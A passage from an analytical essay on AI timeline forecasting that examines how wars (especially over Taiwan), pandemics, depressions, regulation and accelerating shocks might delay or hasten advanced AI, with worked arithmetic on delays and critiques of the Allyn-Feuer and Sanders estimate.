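| Advanced AI itself | It might, for example, warn people to slow down | 90% |
| War | 40% chance of a severe war, about 75% chance that it delays AI past 2042 | 70% |
| Pandemic | 5% for a natural pandemic, 5% for an engineered one | 90% |
| Depression | 10% chance of a depression, half of which cause a delay past the deadline | 95% |
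| All five | Product | 38% |

The 38% chance of avoiding all five disruptions reduces the overall estimate from 1.1% to 0.4%. Two of the five, regulation and AI-caused delay, are feedback because they result from AI itself. The chance of avoiding both is 63%, and the chance of avoiding the three external shocks is 60%, so the two groups lower the estimate by about the same amount.

War is the largest external risk. Six superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. If the yearly risk stays the same, the chance over 15 years is 36%. Metaculus gave a 40% chance of an invasion of Taiwan by 2035. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders at first leaned towards about 30% for a war over Taiwan and 10% for a world war. They settled on 40% for any severe war because they expected AI progress to give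 rival countries a reason to attack.

If five kinds of rare event each happen once a century on average, the chance of at least one within 20 years is about 63%. Even a short delay could matter. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if AI met their definition by 2043, it would probably do so in the last five years before that deadline, so a setback of a few years could make it miss the date.

They advise readers who expect the milestone within five or ten years to lower their estimates of these risks substantially. A rough calculation for five years combines the superforecasters' 14% chance of conflict with the same 75% chance of delay, which gives a risk of about 10% that war delays AI. The pandemic and depression risks shrink to about 3% and 1%. The chance that at least one of the three shocks delays AI falls from 40% to about 14%.

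Their 40% over 20 years works out to about 23% per decade, roughly double the one in ten that the historical counts suggested for an external shock breaking a trend. The two figures measure different things, because a shock can delay a milestone past its deadline without breaking the trend.

They wrote that a war involving the United States or Taiwan would probably delay their milestone by years, because chip supply chains are so complex. The United States has since gone to war with Iran, in 2026, and chip sales still beat the industry's pre-war forecast by a wide margin. That counts against their claim about American wars in general, but not about a war involving Taiwan, which would put the chip factories themselves at risk.

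### Are the risks independent, and is a delay a failure?

Critics objected that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied probabilities that are not independent. A war could cause a depression, for example, so a world that avoids war is more likely to avoid a depression. Sanders replied that they had estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had succeeded. Their figure for chip production, for instance, would have been much lower if they had not assumed great progress in AI.

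Multiplying the conditional probabilities is correct if each one is right, but people find it hard to imagine a world in which several unlikely things have already happened. One critic gave an example, which Sanders accepted as a great criticism. If companies have massively expanded chip production, as the fifth step requires, they will probably have built many of the new factories outside Taiwan. An invasion of Taiwan would then do less damage than it would today, so the estimated 70% chance of avoiding a delay from war may be too low.

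If the five risks overlapped completely, so that any world that escaped the largest one escaped them all, the chance of avoiding delay would be 70% instead of 38%. The overall estimate would then rise from 0.4% to about 0.7% at most, so the low overall estimate depends mainly on the five technical steps. However, someone who considers those steps nearly certain would arrive at a forecast between about 38% and 70%, depending on how much the risks overlap.

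Another objection was that a war makes advanced AI harder to build but not impossible, so a forecaster should add up the delays instead of multiplying the chances of avoiding each shock. Sanders answered that the figures are the chances that no such event pushes the milestone past 2043, not the chances of avoiding wars and pandemics altogether. He thought most wars, pandemics and depressions would not delay it that long.

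His answer clarifies what the numbers mean, but it also shows that they are useful only for judging whether a milestone will arrive by a deadline. The chance of missing a deadline depends on both the size of the delay and the time left before the deadline. A three-year delay causes a miss if the milestone was due in 2041 but not if it was due in 2035. A planner who needs to know how much computing power firms will use in 2032 needs the size of the delay itself.

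### A war over Taiwan that has nothing to do with AI

AI forecasters have often treated a war over Taiwan as a result of competition in AI. In *AI 2027*, China considers invading or blockading the island because the United States has more computing power. Another argument is that China could act for reasons unrelated to AI, before either government pays much attention to advanced AI. The war would then be an external shock to AI development, and forecasters should account for it even if they expect no arms race.

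Several facts support this. China's leader, Xi Jinping, has told the armed forces to be able to take Taiwan by 2027. China is building barges suited to landing troops on beaches and using civilian ferries in military exercises. Xi is in his seventies, and China's slower growth and ageing population may make later attempts harder. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, an online essay, adds that the wars in Ukraine and Iran tie down American forces. For example, the United States moved missile defences from South Korea to the Gulf.

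The same essay notes that being ready for a war in 2027 is not the same as planning one. If the United States gained control over more Middle Eastern oil, it would have more power over China's supplies. Russia's experience in Ukraine may discourage an invasion of Taiwan by showing how heavy the losses can be. China and Taiwan have had an unofficial ceasefire since 1979.

The later a forecaster expects advanced AI to arrive, the more the forecast should allow for a war over Taiwan happening first. At the superforecasters' rate, the chance of a conflict is about 3% a year, which comes to 11% over the four years to Kokotajlo's median date of 2030 and 30% over the twelve years to Ord's 2038. Traders on Manifold, a prediction site, have been more pessimistic, putting the chance of an invasion before 2030 at about 37%.

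Estimates of the damage from losing Taiwan's chip-making capacity vary widely. Taiwan had 92% of the world's most advanced capacity in 2019. Sanders expected that losing it would cause a delay of a few years, because Nvidia would have to get factory space at Samsung, adapt its designs to Samsung's methods, and wait for new factories. One estimate is that other manufacturers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, which makes most of Taiwan's advanced chips. A much more pessimistic estimate, from 2022, is that world production of processors would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. TSMC has since opened a factory in Arizona, so the worst case is probably less severe now.

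*AI 2027 versus World War 2027* describes a scenario in which economic warfare bursts the American AI bubble and China's AI industry becomes the world's largest by 2030. One commenter on the essay expected the end of trade between the two countries to cause an economic crisis that would hold back AI in both. Another thought the loss of Taiwan, which would leave both countries with fewer chips, might also leave them with similar amounts of computing power. Neither would then have enough of a lead to slow down if its AI systems became dangerous.

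### How one shock moves a date

Suppose AI capability doubles every four months and a milestone is nine doublings away. Without a shock, AI reaches the milestone in 36 months. Now suppose a shock at month 12 makes each doubling take eight months for the next two years.

| Month | Doublings without the shock | Doublings with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 |
| 24 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 36 | 9 | 6 |
| 48 | 12 | 9 |

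AI reaches the milestone at month 48, only a year late despite the two-year shock, because progress continues at half speed. In general, a shock that lasts *L* months and multiplies the doubling time by *k* causes a delay of *L*(1 − 1/*k*) months, provided that it ends before AI reaches the milestone. A complete halt for two years would cause a two-year delay. A shock that doubled the doubling time starting at month 30 would cause a delay of only six months, because AI would reach the milestone at month 42, before the shock ended.

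This is a level shift. By month 48, capability has doubled nine times instead of twelve, so it is one-eighth of what it would have been.

If there is a 25% chance that a shock delays the date from month 36 to month 48, the mean date is month 39 (0.75 × 36 + 0.25 × 48). The median stays at month 36 because the shock doesn't happen in three out of four futures. A forecaster who accounts for the risk but publishes only a median can therefore give the same date as one who ignores it. Forecasters of AI, like forecasters of other trends, can avoid this problem by showing separate forecasts with and without the shock.

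Several modest risks together can move a forecast's median even when none of them would alone. If three independent shocks each have a 25% chance of adding a year to a forecast of month 36, the chance that none happens is 42%, so the median moves to month 48. The mean moves to month 45. A forecaster who considers the shocks one at a time would find each too unlikely to change the median and miss their combined effect.

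### Models, computing capacity and everyday use

The worked example tracks only what AI models can do. A shock may affect computing capacity and everyday use at different times or by different amounts.

| Shock | What models can do | Computing capacity | Everyday use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of Taiwan's chip factories | Delayed, perhaps by less than capacity | Far below plan for years | Continues on existing chips, probably at higher prices |
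| Deep recession | Slower if investors stop paying for training | Slower construction | Uncertain, since firms have less money but more reason to cut costs |
| Strict rules on using AI at work | Little change at first | Less reason to build | Delayed, possibly for years |
| Pause in training | Delayed | Little change | Little change at first |

These likely first effects spread because AI companies need income from users to pay for the data centres they need to train models.

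Forecasters disagree about how quickly a shortage of chips would hold back models. In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects a shortage of computing power around 2028. He thinks it could slow AI more than he expects if improvements in methods depend on having many chips for experiments. He attributes Kokotajlo's earlier dates partly to an argument, which Alexander says he cannot fully follow, that a shortage would not slow these improvements much. If Kokotajlo is right, the loss of Taiwan would reduce computing capacity much more than it would hold back the capability of models.

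Alexander also separates capability from use. He gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He also estimates the "diffusion gap", the time until AI actually does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that this gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them.

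He expects a long gap mainly because of regulation. It accounts for almost all of the chance he gives to a gap of more than ten years, although he notes that rules have delayed the self-driving taxi company Waymo by only about five. A forecast of use is therefore probably more sensitive to rules than to chips. If the gap stayed the same, a shock that delayed capable models by a year, as in the worked example, would delay use by about a year. New rules that lengthened the gap by five years would delay use by five years, even if they did not affect the models.

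Some of those rules might follow an accident. Alexander gives a 50% chance that, before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop, an AI-related disaster or near miss will frighten people as much as the September 2001 attacks or the first weeks of the pandemic did. Such an event would be feedback rather than an external shock, so a forecast that excludes outside events would still have to allow for it.

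### Shocks that could speed things up

The 2020 pandemic increased remote work by forcing people to try it, and a shock could do the same for AI. If a new pandemic kept half of an insurance company's claims staff at home sick, the company might pay to connect an AI system to its files and teach staff to check the results. It might then keep using the system, as many firms kept remote work. Alexander attributes the diffusion gap partly to the need to train AI for specific jobs and get past regulatory hurdles, and an emergency could remove both obstacles at once.

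A shock that forced people to try AI would probably have a smaller effect than the lockdowns had on remote work. Any firm can already try the technology, so AI may be more like online shopping, which mostly returned towards its old trend after the lockdowns. A forced trial would probably matter most where rules or professional habits now prevent people from using AI.

War could also increase spending on AI. Governments might race to develop it as they did nuclear weapons, or merge their countries' AI companies and pay for their computing power. One critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders guessed that an invasion of Taiwan had about a 20% chance of making their milestone more likely by 2043, or higher if the war began by 2030. But the invasion would also destroy chip factories, leaving fewer chips for governments to buy.

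Another critic challenged their whole method because all five of their shocks delay AI. He added three events that could speed it up: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive but very capable AI, and an economic boom that floods AI with investment. If each has a 5% chance of putting AI on track when it would otherwise miss the deadline, the overall estimate rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Sanders called it very reasonable to include such events and agreed that they raise the estimate considerably.

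The critic's 5% figures are as much a guess as theirs. Events that speed AI up may deserve lower probabilities, because a war could easily stop a technology that is barely on schedule, but a boom might not be enough for one that is decades behind. At 1% each, the estimate would be about 3%. The estimate is 0.4%, 3% or 14% depending on three probabilities for which there is almost no evidence.

### Could AI progress absorb a shock?

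Some people expect AI progress to continue through almost any recession. One critic of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that the numbers of research papers, patents and researchers, and the size of AI models, do not seem to fall after financial crises. He also argued that investors who had to cut back would keep funding the most promising technology. He thought perhaps one financial crisis in ten would seriously delay advanced AI, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had assumed that one depression in two would.

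Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their higher figure partly on the 1930s. People went on inventing during the Great Depression, but American patent applications fell by more than 40% and did not return to their peak until the 1960s. They also suggest that the mild 1969 recession delayed travel to other planets by decades, because Congress cut funding for the work planned after the Apollo moon landings. The two sides are partly describing shocks of different sizes, since the critic's evidence comes from crises much milder than the Depression.

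The chip shortage that began in 2020 shows how slowly the chip industry can recover even when money is available. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when sales collapsed, and chip factories had no spare capacity for them when demand returned. Carmakers lost an estimated 11 million vehicles and $210 billion in sales in 2021 alone. They buy only about a tenth of the world's chips, and mostly not the most advanced kinds, yet chipmakers took around three years to catch up. AI companies would need far more chips than carmakers did to recover from the loss of Taiwan.

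The evidence that AI can withstand a financial shock also comes mostly from years when AI research cost little. In 2009, a university team could keep training small models on computers it already owned. The critic conceded that cuts in investment might start to matter once the best models became extremely expensive, which is probably true now, given this year's spending on data centres. A fall in investment today would affect model training much sooner than it did after 2008.
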